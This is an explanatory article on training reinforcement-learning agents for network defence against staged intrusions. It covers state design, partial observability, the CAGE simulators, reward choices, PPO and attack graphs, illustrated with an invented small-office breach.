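# Reinforcement learning for cyber defence against multi-stage intrusions: what the agent's state must contain

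## What must a defensive agent do during a staged intrusion?

Autonomous cyber defence uses software agents that respond to an attack on a computer network without waiting for a person to approve each step. An agent reads alerts and logs and picks a response, such as disconnecting a machine or locking an account. One way to train it is reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. In *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense*, Oesch, Austria and colleagues (2024) attributed the appeal of these agents to the shortage of skilled defenders and the growing volume of attacks, but noted that nobody was yet using them in practice.

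The problem is hard because of the advanced persistent threat (APT), a skilled, patient attacker who works through several stages towards a goal such as espionage or sabotage. NIST, the US standards institute, defines an APT as one that pursues its objectives repeatedly over a long period and adapts to the defender's resistance. An agent that has only learned to beat one fixed attack routine has not yet faced an APT in this sense.

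In *Learning the APT Kill Chain*, Phan and Bauschert (2026) divide an intrusion into six stages. Reconnaissance is the search for a way in, and initial compromise is the first foothold. Privilege escalation means gaining higher rights, such as administrator access, on a machine the attacker has already entered. Lateral movement means using one compromised machine to enter others. Command and control is the channel that carries the attacker's instructions to infected machines, and exfiltration is the theft of data. Phan and Bauschert suggest that a defender who knows the stage can watch selectively during reconnaissance and contain aggressively during lateral movement.

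### One intrusion in a small office

An invented firm has ten workstations, an internet-facing mail server, an authentication server that checks everyone's passwords, and a file server that holds the customer records. One administrator looks after all of it.

The bookkeeper, at Workstation 4, opens an attachment that looks like an invoice. A macro in it starts a script that downloads and runs a small program. The attacker can now run commands on Workstation 4, but only with the bookkeeper's rights. According to a table in the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2024), this step should show up in the email and web proxy logs and in the workstation's event log. The program also contacts an outside server every few minutes to fetch instructions, which leaves entries in the firewall and DNS logs.

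The defender can keep watching, which disrupts nothing but leaves the attacker free to act. It can also analyse the machine by listing its processes or copying its memory, which takes time but may settle whether the alert was real. Stronger responses have known side effects. CISA's *Eviction Strategies Tool Released* (2025) announced a database of countermeasures for use after a break-in, and its entries list risks alongside the intended effects. Killing the malicious program stops it running, but CISA's *Identify and Terminate Suspicious Processes* (2025) warns that a wrong guess can break a legitimate application, and responders must also remove any scheduled task or registry key that would restart the program. Cutting Workstation 4 off from the network blocks outside instructions and movement to other machines. Actions that the attacker has already automated may continue, according to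 CISA's *Isolate Endpoints from Network* (2025), and the bookkeeper loses network access until someone reconnects the machine.

Suppose the defender only watches. A week later, the administrator logs in to Workstation 4 to repair a printer driver. Windows keeps login secrets in the memory of a process named LSASS. The attacker has meanwhile used a local software flaw to gain full rights on the workstation, and now reads that memory and copies the administrator's credential. This leaves a record of one process reading another's memory.

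This step changes the defender's problem the most, because the attacker can now come back through any machine that accepts the administrator's login. Wiping and rebuilding Workstation 4 would have ended the intrusion the day before, but now the responses that still work are those aimed at the account. MITRE's *Evict*, part of a catalogue of defensive techniques, distinguishes locking an account, which disables it temporarily, from revoking a credential, which deletes it permanently. Either one also stops the administrator from working. If the defender cannot tell whose passwords the attacker has, it must reset everyone's. According to CISA's *Reset User Account Passwords* (2025), this floods the helpdesk and leaves remote staff unable to work until they log in again. Resetting passwords in batches eases the load, but the attacker's open sessions may survive until the compromised account is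 reset.

Responders to real APTs have had to act without knowing whether the attacker had stolen credentials. After attackers hid code in updates to SolarWinds' network-management software in 2020, CISA's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* told one category of affected agencies that if they could not confirm that all their credential activity was benign, they should assume the attacker had the highest administrator rights on the affected server and, in many cases, had held them for months.

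In the office, the attacker next uses the administrator's credential to log in to the file server with a standard remote-administration tool. The attacker now has the customer records and a second foothold. The trace is a valid login to an administrator's account from the bookkeeper's workstation. CISA's playbooks list this kind of mismatch between user and credential as a sign of lateral movement, but they also caution responders to check that a suspected incident is not just an administrator using remote tools. The possible responses are the same as before, but more disruptive. Isolating the file server halts everyone who needs a file. Rebuilding it causes downtime and loses whatever staff have saved since the last clean backup. CISA's *Rebuild Compromised Host* (2025) adds that a defender who misjudges the scope of the compromise may end up repeatedly removing the same attacker's access.

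Finally, the attacker compresses the customer records and sends them out. CISA's table lists the same log sources for exfiltration and command and control, so the defender has to distinguish theft from routine instruction traffic by volume, timing or destination. Isolating the file server can still protect any records the attacker has not yet sent.

The right time for a defender to respond depends on what the attacker already holds, and it is not always at the first alert. CISA warns that some attackers watch the defenders and change their methods once they notice a response, so a partial clean-up can leave the intrusion active but hidden from the defender. Attackers also tend to keep several back doors and can use one to re-enter areas that the defender has just cleaned. However, waiting gives the attacker time to do damage while the defender is still working out the full extent of the intrusion.

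### Why the stages give no timetable

Defenders describe such steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour maintained by the US non-profit MITRE. Its top level is the tactic, which MITRE defines as the "why" of an action. Under Credential Access, for example, the adversary is trying to steal account names and passwords. Techniques, the level below, are the ways of achieving tactics. The October release in MITRE's *Updates* (2026) has 15 tactics and 227 techniques for enterprise networks. Many older papers list 14 tactics because they predate April, when MITRE split Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment (*Updates*, 2026, April notes).

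Phan and Bauschert condense this catalogue into six stages, which loses some distinctions. The theft of the administrator's credential has its own tactic in ATT&CK, but the nearest fit among the six stages is privilege escalation. Stage labels are a convenience, and careful people may label the same event differently. Phan and Bauschert give programs that start themselves from the Windows registry as an example of privilege escalation, while CISA's table lists them under persistence, the attacker's effort to keep a foothold.

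The stages also do not happen in a fixed order. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* describe the tactics as unordered and add that a single intrusion may not include all of them. In the office, command and control began within minutes of the first click and continued alongside the other stages until the end. An attacker who reaches the file server may well start exploring and stealing passwords again.

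*The Procedural Semantics Gap in Structured CTI* (2025) looked for a common script in the campaigns that ATT&CK records. It compared campaigns by the longest series of techniques they shared in the same order, and these series were consistently short, even between campaigns that analysts attribute to the same group. ATT&CK does not record the order in which attackers acted, so the researchers first had to arrange the techniques by tactic. The result applies to public records and shows little about real timing, but it does mean that those records do not contain a standard sequence of moves that an agent could be given to expect.

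### The defender's problem in the terms of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning requires the problem to be described as a series of time steps. At each step t, the world is in some state sₜ, which consists of the facts about the network and the attacker that determine what can happen next. The agent takes an action aₜ from a fixed list, such as "isolate the file server", and receives a numerical reward rₜ. The world then moves to a new state. In the office example, the designer might subtract 1 point for every step that a workstation spends offline, 5 for locking the administrator out and 100 for losing the customer records. The agent's policy, written π, is its rule for choosing actions, and training adjusts this rule to raise the total reward.

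The reward has to capture everything the designer wants. *SoK* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026), a review of 66 papers on deep reinforcement learning in security, gives the example of a badly chosen reward that leads a policy to lock every account. This keeps out intruders, but it also keeps out all legitimate users.

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which McFadden and colleagues write as a tuple (S, A, R, T, γ). S is the set of possible states and A the set of actions. R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s. T gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and action. The last item, γ, is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. The agent's objective is to maximise

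E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …],

the reward it can expect over the whole episode, with each further step into the future weighted down by another factor of γ.

The discount factor matters a good deal against a patient attacker. Suppose an attacker will steal the customer records in twenty steps, a loss of 100 points, and the agent can prevent this only by acting now, at a penalty of 30 points. The discounted loss is about 82 points with γ = 0.99, so the agent should act, but only about 12 points with γ = 0.9, so the best policy is to allow the theft.

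The Markov property is the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. If the state of the office includes the fact that the attacker holds the administrator's credential, how the attacker got it doesn't affect what can happen next. Without that fact in the state, what happens next would also depend on the history.

A real defender never has the full state. McFadden and colleagues name stolen credentials and established persistence as the typical hidden facts. The appropriate model is therefore a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent receives observations instead of the true state. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (Palmer, Parry and colleagues, 2024) defines a POMDP as the tuple (S, A, R, T, Ω, O, γ). This adds Ω and O to an MDP and leaves the objective unchanged. Ω is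 the set of possible observations, and O(o | s, a) is the probability of observation o in state s after action a. For the office, O would include the chance that the memory read on Workstation 4 triggers an alert and the chance of a false alarm on a quiet day.

A POMDP does not model the attacker separately but includes the attacker's behaviour in the transition function T. That works if the attacker follows a fixed strategy. For an attacker who also learns, Palmer and colleagues use Markov games, in which each side has its own actions and rewards. NIST's description of an APT fits a Markov game better, so including the attacker in T is already a simplification.

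Three things that the word "state" often covers need to stay apart. The first is the true state sₜ, which includes what the attacker knows and holds. The observation oₜ is what reaches the defender at one step, such as alerts and scan results. The agent's state, here zₜ, is the summary on which the policy acts, and its designer may build it from everything observed and done so far:

zₜ = f(o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, oₜ).

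The function f may throw away all but the latest observation, or it may keep a long record.

In CybORG, a widely used training simulator, the agent receives much less information than the simulator records. Oesch and colleagues describe the version used for CAGE 2, a public challenge. The simulator keeps the addresses, connections and running services of every machine, but by default the agent receives only two fields per machine. One gives the attacker's action against that machine in the previous turn, if any, and the other gives how far the machine is compromised. Neither field can record a stolen password. By default, the defender could also see every attacker action. Oesch and colleagues replaced this with detection rates they considered realistic, such as 50% for a new user account and 5% for a new session, and the change affected the agent's performance.

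In the office example, the network is quiet just after the defender rebuilds Workstation 4. The defender should revoke the administrator's credential if the attacker copied it last week, and do nothing if the attacker never reached it. If the agent's state holds only current alerts and a list of infected machines, it can't distinguish these situations, a problem called state aliasing, and its policy must treat them alike however long it trains. If the theft happened in one such case out of ten, and an attacker who keeps the credential always takes the records, then revoking every time loses 5 points per case and never revoking loses 10 on average. An agent whose state still contained last week's memory read, and could rely on it, would revoke only when necessary and lose half a point on average.

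McFadden and colleagues measured this effect outside network defence, in an agent that builds attacks on web pages. The agent's original input used one number for several kinds of HTML tag. When they retrained it with a separate number for each kind, the input grew from 47 values to 53, and the share of vulnerabilities the agent found rose from 75.2% to 85.3% across 20 runs. The confidence intervals overlap widely, so the size of the gain is uncertain. McFadden and colleagues also reviewed 66 papers, on topics from malware to network defence, and found that 40 did not deal fully with hidden information.

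Each field added to the agent's state multiplies the situations the agent must learn to tell apart, and a real network cannot supply some fields. Candidate fields include a map of the steps open to the attacker, a memory of past alerts, a running estimate of the attacker's stage, and a record of which process caused which event. What must the state contain for the agent to be able to learn the right response?

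## How is such an agent trained?

*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) explains that defending agents normally train in a simulator because they learn by trial and error, and a working network is a bad place to make errors. The machines, the users and the attacker are all parts of the simulator, so the agent can learn only from what its programmers included. CAGE 2 is one of the most widely used of these simulators, and it is small enough to describe in full.

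### One episode of CAGE 2

CAGE 2 simulates a factory network of 13 machines in three subnets. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes the layout. The first subnet has five user workstations. The second has three enterprise servers and the defender's machine. The third has three operational hosts and the operational server, which the factory needs in order to run. Firewalls block the direct route from the first subnet to the third, so the attacker has to cross all three.

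The attacker is a script that starts every episode with root access (full administrator rights) on one workstation, and the defender can't evict it from there. To take another machine, it must discover the machine, scan it for services, exploit one of them and escalate to root. An exploit usually gives ordinary user rights but sometimes gives root at once. Escalation never fails, so the attacker is easiest to stop in the short gap between exploit and escalation. On the operational server, the attacker can also use an action called Impact, which disrupts the factory.

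The defender takes one action per step for the whole network. Monitor looks for activity everywhere, and Analyse examines one machine closely. Remove throws the attacker off a machine only if the attacker doesn't yet have root. Restore returns a machine to a clean copy and works even if the attacker has root, but it carries a penalty. The defender can also set up decoys, which are fake services that take one step to deploy and usually delay the attacker by at least two. Kiely and colleagues list eight kinds of decoy. Analyse, Remove, Restore and the eight decoys can each target any of the 13 machines. Adding Monitor and Sleep (do nothing) gives 145 possible actions.

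None of the 145 actions involves an account. In the office example, the attacker still had the administrator's credential after Workstation 4 was rebuilt, but in CAGE 2 a successful Restore ends the attacker's access to the restored machine, unless it is the starting workstation. An agent trained in CAGE 2 therefore has no opportunity to learn how to respond to a stolen credential, whatever its state contains.

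### What the agent receives

The agent receives two fields for each machine, each two bits long, for a total of 52 bits across the network. In *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (Foley, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the activity field can show no activity, a scan or an exploit, and the access field can show no access, user access or administrator access.

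A 52-bit observation can take at most 2⁵² values, or about 4.5 × 10¹⁵. In *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model*, Le and Stadler (2025) reconstructed the simulator's rules, partly from its source code, and estimated that it has about 10³⁹ true states. Many states must therefore look identical to an agent that sees only the latest observation.

Some of these situations need different responses. In Le and Stadler's reconstruction, an exploit raises the same alarm whether it gave the attacker user rights or root, and Analyse returns the same result for both until the attacker takes the escalation step. Remove works against user rights but fails against root, and the machine shows the same marker afterwards whether or not it succeeded.

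This may explain why two of the top three CAGE 2 agents often used Restore when they didn't need to. In *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms*, Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues (2025) found that in roughly 65–70% of the cases where these agents used Restore, the attacker had only user rights, so Remove would have worked just as well without a penalty. An agent that can't tell whether Remove will work has some reason to accept the penalty for Restore, which is sure to work.

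### The reward, step by step

Kiely and colleagues give the reward for each step as

R = −0.1 × (H − 1) − S − B − 10 × I.

H is the number of hosts on which the attacker has root, and S is the number of servers. B is 1 if the defender used Restore in this step, and I is 1 if the attacker disrupted the operational server. Subtracting 1 from H cancels the workstation that the attacker holds from the start, so a perfect defence scores zero. Le and Stadler's version also penalises user-level access.

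Suppose the attacker already has root on one more workstation and now goes for an enterprise server. In each step the defender moves first.

| Step | Defender | Attacker | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monitor | Exploits the server and gains user rights | −0.1 |
| 2 | Analyse the server | Escalates to root | −0.1 − 1 = −1.1 |
| 3 | Monitor | Scans another server | −0.1 − 1 = −1.1 |
| 4 | Restore the server | Scans another server | −0.1 − 1 = −1.1 |
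| 5 | Monitor | Scans the first server again | −0.1 |

The total is −3.5. A Remove in step 2 would have caught the attacker while it had only user rights, and the five-step total would have been −0.5 if the attacker had not got back in. A defender that never responds may eventually lose 12.1 points per step: 10 for the disruption, 1 for each of the two servers and 0.1 for the workstation.

These penalties reflect judgements about what matters. One Restore carries the same penalty as ten steps of root access on a workstation or one step on a server.

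### How PPO turns rewards into a policy

Most of these agents learn with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The policy is a neural network that takes the agent's state and returns a probability for each action. Its parameters, θ, start out random, so the agent initially acts randomly. PPO then repeats a cycle of three operations.

Training begins with the agent playing a batch of episodes with its current policy and recording every state, action, probability and reward. Le and Stadler used batches of 100 episodes with 100 steps each.

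PPO then estimates the advantage of each action, which is how much better the action turned out than the agent's average choice in the same state:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Q is the expected total reward after action a in state s, and V is the expected total if the agent follows its policy from s. A second neural network, the critic, learns to estimate V. In the example above, suppose the critic estimates V at −3.4 from step 2 onwards, the same total the defender received. In another episode the agent happens to try Remove and receives −0.4. Ignoring discounting, the estimated advantage of Remove is +3.0.

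The last operation changes θ so that actions with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely. One lucky episode should not overturn the whole policy, so PPO limits the size of the change. It takes the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one, ρ = π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s), and maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A).

The clip function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Le and Stadler set ε to 0.2. If Remove had a probability of 10% and a positive advantage, raising that probability above 12% in this round would bring no further gain in the objective. If its advantage were negative, lowering the probability below 8% would bring no further gain. The agent then collects new episodes with the updated policy. Le and Stadler repeated this cycle 400 times, for a total of 4 million steps, and Foley and colleagues trained for 10 million.

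State aliasing harms training by distorting the advantage estimate. If the agent's state is the same whether the attacker has user rights or root, PPO in effect averages the results of the Remove action over both cases. The policy then moves towards whichever action does best on average.

### Two attackers and a specialist for each

CAGE 2 has two active attack scripts. B-line starts with the layout of the network and takes the shortest route to the operational server. Meander starts without the layout and tries to gain root on every machine in a subnet before it moves on. A third script, Sleep, does nothing, which shows whether the defender leaves a quiet network alone.

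Foley and colleagues trained separate agents against the B-line and Meander attackers, then tested each agent against both. Over 1,000 episodes of 100 steps, their best B-line specialist averaged −12.95 against B-line and −269.64 against Meander. The Meander specialist's average fell far less, from −17.71 against Meander to −24.91 against B-line. Foley and colleagues suggest that an attacker that explores widely forces the defender to learn more general strategies.

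The remedy was a hierarchical agent, in which a controller identifies the attacker and hands over to the matching specialist. The two scripted attackers, B-line and Meander, differ in their first four steps, because only Meander scans two different machines that early. One controller had this rule built in, and another learned to identify the attacker from the last four observations. Both were right in every test episode. With the learned controller, the combined agent scored about −13 against B-line and −17.6 against Meander. The agent needs a short memory because a single observation can't identify the attacker. It also depends on the attacker following one of the two scripts.

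Kiely and colleagues found that hierarchical agents did best in most trials among those submitted to the challenge. But a hierarchical design did not guarantee a good score. Against Meander over 100 steps, the best hierarchical entry scored about −17 and the worst about −58.

An agent can also score highly while behaving oddly. Claypoole and colleagues found that 56% of the winning agent's actions were Removes, but only about one action in 400 was a Remove on a machine where the attacker had user rights. Remove carries no penalty, so the agent lost only a step each time and had little reason to stop.

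### Several defenders in CAGE 4

CAGE 4 replaces the single defender with a team, and its episodes last 500 steps. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) describes a scripted attacker that draws its next move at random from a table of probabilities. For example, once it has root on a machine and has finished exploring from there, it is equally likely to disrupt operations or degrade services. Simulated users also work on the network, and the reward falls when they lose work or can't reach a service.

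Actions in CAGE 4 can take several steps, and the simulator discards any order for an agent that is still busy. The documented observation doesn't show whether the agent is busy. The two best-known defenders, KEEP and H-MARL Expert, both use added code that reads this from the simulator.

KEEP uses a graph network, a neural network that treats machines as nodes and their connections as edges. It describes each machine by combining the machine's features with those of its neighbours, and the same calculation works for any number of machines. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) trained five KEEP agents independently, one for each segment of the network.

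H-MARL Expert, described in *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense* (2024), is hierarchical but divides the work by task, whereas Foley and colleagues divided it by attacker. Its designers used expert knowledge to split defence into sub-tasks, trained a sub-policy for each and added a master policy that chooses among them. The hierarchy learned faster than a single PPO policy. The published scores are −193.68 for KEEP and −129.53 for H-MARL Expert. Rice and colleagues reproduced both closely but question what such scores measure.

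### Choosing what to reward

In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) tested whether the hand-set penalties of CAGE 2 train the agent to behave as intended, by comparing the standard reward with several simpler ones. Their "sparse positive" reward gives 1 point for each step in which no machine is compromised and the attacker is still confined to the user subnet, and 0 otherwise.

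Total rewards from different reward functions are not comparable, so Bates and colleagues counted compromised machines instead, including any that the attacker took and lost within one step. For each reward function, they trained 25 agents for 2.5 million steps against B-line and tested each agent in 1,000 episodes. They used MiniCAGE, a faster version of the simulator with its bugs removed. *CybORG++* (2024) reports that the original simulator labelled the decoy for one service as another.

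PPO agents trained with the sparse reward averaged 1.29 compromised machines, and those trained with the standard reward averaged 1.41. The confidence intervals just overlap. The agents' behaviour differed much more, as these averages per 100-step episode show.

| | Standard reward | Sparse positive reward |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's root access, workstations | 4.20 | 20.64 |
| Attacker's root access, enterprise machines | 21.80 | 1.31 |
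| Attacker's root access, operational server | 8.12 | 0.33 |
| Disruptions of the operational server | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| Restores of workstations | 16.31 | 62.93 |
| Restores of enterprise machines | 57.36 | 3.01 |

The agents trained with the sparse reward repeatedly restored workstations, which kept the attacker in the user subnet. The standard reward penalises a Restore there ten times as heavily as a step of attacker root access, and the agents trained with it defended mostly one subnet further in.

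The CAGE 2 results of Bates and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that sparse rewards produce more effective and less risky agents. The sparse reward led to about nine times as many disruptions of the operational server, the event the defender most needs to prevent. It also led to more compromised machines in the worst 5% of results, 3.11 against 2.02.

The case for sparse rewards is stronger in Yawning Titan, a more abstract simulator, where the largest test network was a line of 50 machines. Bates and colleagues gave the agent +1 when no machines were compromised and −1 when all of them were. When the two sides moved in a fixed order, 49 of 50 training runs found the best possible policy, compared with none under a standard reward. When the order varied at random, agents trained with the sparse reward still had 18 compromised machines on average, compared with 31 under the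 standard reward.

A sparse reward also has to occur often enough for the agent to learn from it. In CAGE 2, the agent trained only with a penalty of −1 for disruption of the operational server had the worst result, with 2.77 compromised machines. As such an agent improves, it receives the penalty less often and has little left to learn from.

### Advice from a language model

All of these rewards give the agent one number for the whole network, without showing which action on which machine earned it. Martinez, Satyam and colleagues (2026), in *Ask the Expert*, added hints about actions on particular machines during training. Their program stores situations in which an intrusion has just spread to a new machine. After a warm-up period, it sends up to 20 of the worst recent ones to the language model Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite once every ten batches. For CAGE 2, the model must answer with Analyse,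 Remove or Restore for particular machines.

When an intrusion spreads to a machine and the agent chooses the action the language model recommended, the agent's reward for that step rises by 0.01. Related actions earn a fraction of this bonus. The language model never acts on the network, and the finished agent runs without it.

The advice mainly sped up early learning. After 100,000 steps of CAGE 2, the advised agents scored −61.3 against B-line, compared with −89.7 for plain PPO, and −98.8 against Meander, compared with −139.9. By 300,000 steps the gaps had shrunk, with scores of −17.9 and −21.5 against B-line and −28.6 and −30.4 against Meander. Training stopped there, at a small fraction of the 10 million steps Foley and colleagues used, so the lead might not last through full training. Martinez and colleagues also tried bonuses based on a formula for the current threat level, and the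 language model's advice did better than these throughout.

The method needs a list of the machines the attacker has just taken, which it gets from the itemised reward. Martinez and colleagues treat this reward as visible to the defender, but CAGE 2 calculates it from the attacker's actual access, and a real network has no such list.

### Training on real software

The alternative to simulation is emulation, in which real operating systems run on virtual machines and scripted tools such as Metasploit or MITRE's Caldera attack them. This produces real alerts, delays and failed commands, but training is slower because the agent has to wait for them.

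Du and Kiekintveld (2026), in *FOE-Dreamer*, trained a defender directly on an emulated network of eight machines. The agent acts every five seconds, so a 100-step episode takes over eight minutes. Eight copies of the network running for three days allow at most about 415,000 steps. At that pace, Foley and colleagues' 10 million steps would take 72 days. Jankowski (2026), in *NetForge RL*, describes a simulator core that runs 250,000 steps per second and would finish them in 40 seconds, not counting the time spent on learning.

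Du and Kiekintveld needed so few steps because their agent learns a model of the network from the data it collects and trains mostly inside that model. Against a cautious attacker who withdraws at the first sign of a decoy, the agent lost an average of 48 points per episode, while the better of two standard methods lost 102 with the same training time. Both attackers in the experiment followed fixed scripts.

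Most researchers train the agent in a simulator, and some then transfer it to an emulator. Du and Kiekintveld cite a success rate of only 66% when CybORG's developers transferred agents from their simulator to the matching emulator. Many studies don't include such a test. *Crossing the Cyber Divide* (2026), for instance, describes a simulator with an emulation mode but leaves the full emulation results to future work.

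*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) trained its agent in a simulator, because training on virtual machines would have taken too long, and then moved it to an emulated network. A translation program converts events on that network into the data model used in training, and turns the agent's choices into commands. The agent never receives an event for which the data model has no field.

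## What does an attack graph tell the agent, and what does it leave out?

An attack graph shows the steps open to an attacker and is built from vulnerabilities, privileges and network connections. A node can stand for anything an attacker might gain, including a stolen password, which the two fields per machine in CAGE 2 cannot represent.

### A graph for the small office

Researchers often draw these graphs with MulVAL, which *A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Attack Graph Analysis* spells out as "multi-host multi-stage vulnerability analysis". The user supplies facts about one network, and MulVAL combines them with general rules about how attacks work. Both are usually in Datalog, a language for logical deduction. For the office, the facts might be:

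- The bookkeeper opens email attachments on Workstation 4.
- Workstation 4 has a local software flaw that gives full rights.
- The administrator logs in to Workstation 4.
- The administrator's account has full rights on the file server.
- Workstation 4 can connect to the file server.
- The file server holds the customer records.

One of the rules, slightly simplified, would be

controls(attacker, S) ← holds(attacker, A), administers(A, S), runs_code(attacker, M), connects(M, S).

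The attacker can control server S if they have the credential of an account A that administers S and a foothold on a machine M that can connect to S. From rules like this, MulVAL would deduce that the attacker can run code on Workstation 4, then gain full rights there, copy the administrator's credential, take over the file server and read the customer records.

Each of these five conclusions becomes a node, with arrows leading to it from whatever it depends on. A rule applies only if all its conditions hold, but one applicable rule is enough to establish a conclusion. If the file server also had a flaw that the attacker could exploit over the network from Workstation 4, the attacker could take over the server without the credential, and locking the administrator's account would no longer protect the server.

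MulVAL works by pure deduction, so it has no probabilities and no explicit moves by attacker or defender (Nyberg, Berglund and colleagues, 2026, *The MAL Simulator*). Training an agent on the graph requires adding both.

### From the graph to a state and a reward

One way to add them is to attach a risk value to every node and edge, and to use the list of values as the agent's state. Phan, Nguyen and Bauschert (2026), in *DeepStage*, give the usual reward for such agents as

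R = (fall in total risk) − λC(a),

where C(a) is the operational cost of action a and λ sets how much that cost counts.

Suppose the attacker is already running code on Workstation 4 with the bookkeeper's rights. The value of each edge is the chance that the attacker succeeds at that step. In this example, the invented values are 0.5 for exploiting the local flaw, 0.8 for copying the credential, and 1 for each of the last two steps. The risk at a node is the chance that the attacker gets that far, multiplied by the damage.

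| What the attacker may gain | Chance | Damage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rights on Workstation 4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| The administrator's credential | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Control of the file server | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| The customer records | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 |

The total risk is 0.43. Patching the flaw on Workstation 4 brings it to zero, because every later step depends on that flaw. In DeepStage, an emergency patch has a cost of 0.40 and λ is 0.1, so the reward is 0.43 − 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.39. Locking the administrator's account has a lower cost, 0.30, but leaves the workstation's risk of 0.15, so the reward is only 0.28 − 0.03 = 0.25 and the agent should patch instead.

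Now suppose the attacker copied the credential last week. All four chances are 1 and the total risk is 1.0.

| Action | Reward if the credential is safe | Reward if the attacker has it |
|---|---|---|
| Patch Workstation 4 | 0.39 | −0.04 |
| Lock the administrator's account | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Log more on Workstation 4 | −0.005 | −0.005 |

The patch now achieves nothing, because the attacker has already used the flaw. But MulVAL's facts about the office are the same in both cases, so it deduces the same graph. Unless an alert changes the risk values, the agent's state is the same too, and the agent patches either way. The graph's node for the stolen credential shows only that a theft is possible.

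Extra logging has a negative reward in both cases because it doesn't lower the risk by itself. It can help only by leading to better actions later, so the agent's state must be able to hold information from the logs.

### The attacker who never loses anything

Most attack graphs assume monotonicity, which means that an attacker who has gained something never loses it. This assumption makes large graphs manageable. Nyberg and colleagues modelled variants of a real test network, and the resulting graphs averaged about 800 attack steps. Each step is either taken or not, so 800 steps allow 2⁸⁰⁰ combinations. If attackers could lose what they had gained, a program looking for everything they might reach would have to consider going back as well as forward through these combinations. With monotonicity, the program can start from what the attacker has and add steps until nothing new follows. It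 adds each step at most once, so it finishes a graph of 800 steps after at most 800 additions.

The saving is smaller for the defender, who still has to work out which of the possible steps the attacker has taken. Monotonicity still helps, however. The five nodes in the office would allow 32 combinations if they were independent, but they form a chain, so the attacker can only be at one of six points along it.

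Monotonicity is a reasonable assumption for information, because an attacker who has read the customer records can't be made to forget them. It fails for access. Rebuilding Workstation 4 removes the attacker's rights there but not the copied credential, so a correct update would clear the first two nodes in the chain and keep the third, even though the third originally depended on the second.

Neither of the easy ways to update the graph does this. If every step stays marked as taken, the agent's state shows a clean workstation as compromised. If MulVAL is run again after the rebuild, it produces the same graph as before the intrusion, because the bookkeeper still opens attachments and the flaw is still there. That graph shows the theft only as a possibility, although it has already happened.

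In the simulator of Nyberg and colleagues, a step the attacker has taken stays compromised even if the defender later blocks it. *Learning automated defense strategies using graph-based cyber attack simulations* (Nyberg and Johnson, 2023) trains a defender in an earlier simulator, which drops this monotonicity for the attacker, so a step stops counting as compromised once the defender protects it. The defender can't undo a defence in either simulator, so an agent can learn when to shut something off, but not when to clean a machine and put it back into use.

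### Two early agents and their successors

Nyberg and Johnson's agent received one bit for each attack step, showing whether the intrusion detector reported it as compromised, and one for each defence, showing whether it was on. The detector made mistakes at set rates. The agent lost 1 point per time step for every active defence and received a larger, one-off penalty for every target the attacker captured.

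The agent was trained with PPO and compared with a "tripwire" rule, which turns on a defence as soon as the detector reports a step that the defence protects. On a small hand-made graph, over 15 combinations of false and missed alerts, the learned policies averaged −50, the tripwire −73 and random choices −72. Since the tripwire did no better than random choices, some of these settings must have been very noisy. The learned policies had their clearest advantage when the detector missed many attacks, because the tripwire can't react to a step that the detector doesn't report.

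The learned policy lost its advantage on larger graphs. Nyberg and Johnson generated graphs of 20, 40, 60 and 80 steps, with 10% false and 10% missed alerts, and the tripwire beat the learned policy on every graph above 20 steps. They used the same training settings for all sizes, which probably hurt the policy's performance on the larger graphs. The policy also sampled its actions from the probabilities it assigned them, so in a long episode it would eventually turn on defences it didn't need, and it could never turn them off.

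The attack graph determined what could happen in the simulation, but the agent received only the list of bits, which did not show which steps led to which. This was a further handicap because the agent had to learn those connections from experience, and larger graphs have more of them.

Le, Epiphaniou and colleagues (2024), in *Automated APT Defense Using Reinforcement Learning and Attack Graph Risk-based Situation Awareness*, built a defender on a MulVAL graph. According to Phan and colleagues, who used this approach as a baseline for DeepStage, its state holds the risk levels of nodes and edges. The agent chooses among eleven mitigations, such as patching, restricting access or isolating a service, and its reward is the fall in risk minus the cost of the action. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* describes the input differently, as a list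 of the attack steps already taken and the defences already on. In the office example, such a list would distinguish a stolen credential from a safe one if the theft raised an alert, whereas risk levels would do so only if alerts changed them.

Le and colleagues tested their agent on an emulated network of five hosts, using the tool Caldera to carry out the attacks. Kyriakopoulos and colleagues continued this work in 2026, but their agent's input still had a fixed number and order of entries, so adding a machine would mean training a new agent.

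Later agents from Nyberg's group used graph networks like KEEP's, which removed that restriction and also gave the agents the connections between nodes. *Structural Generalization in Autonomous Cyber Incident Response with Message-Passing Neural Networks* (2024) found that such agents could defend variants of a network without retraining, although policies trained for one variant did better. Learned policies could also handle large graphs. On Nyberg and colleagues' 800-step graphs, a learned policy had the lowest cost when alerts were noisy, though the hand-written rule was still the best defender when alerts were perfect.

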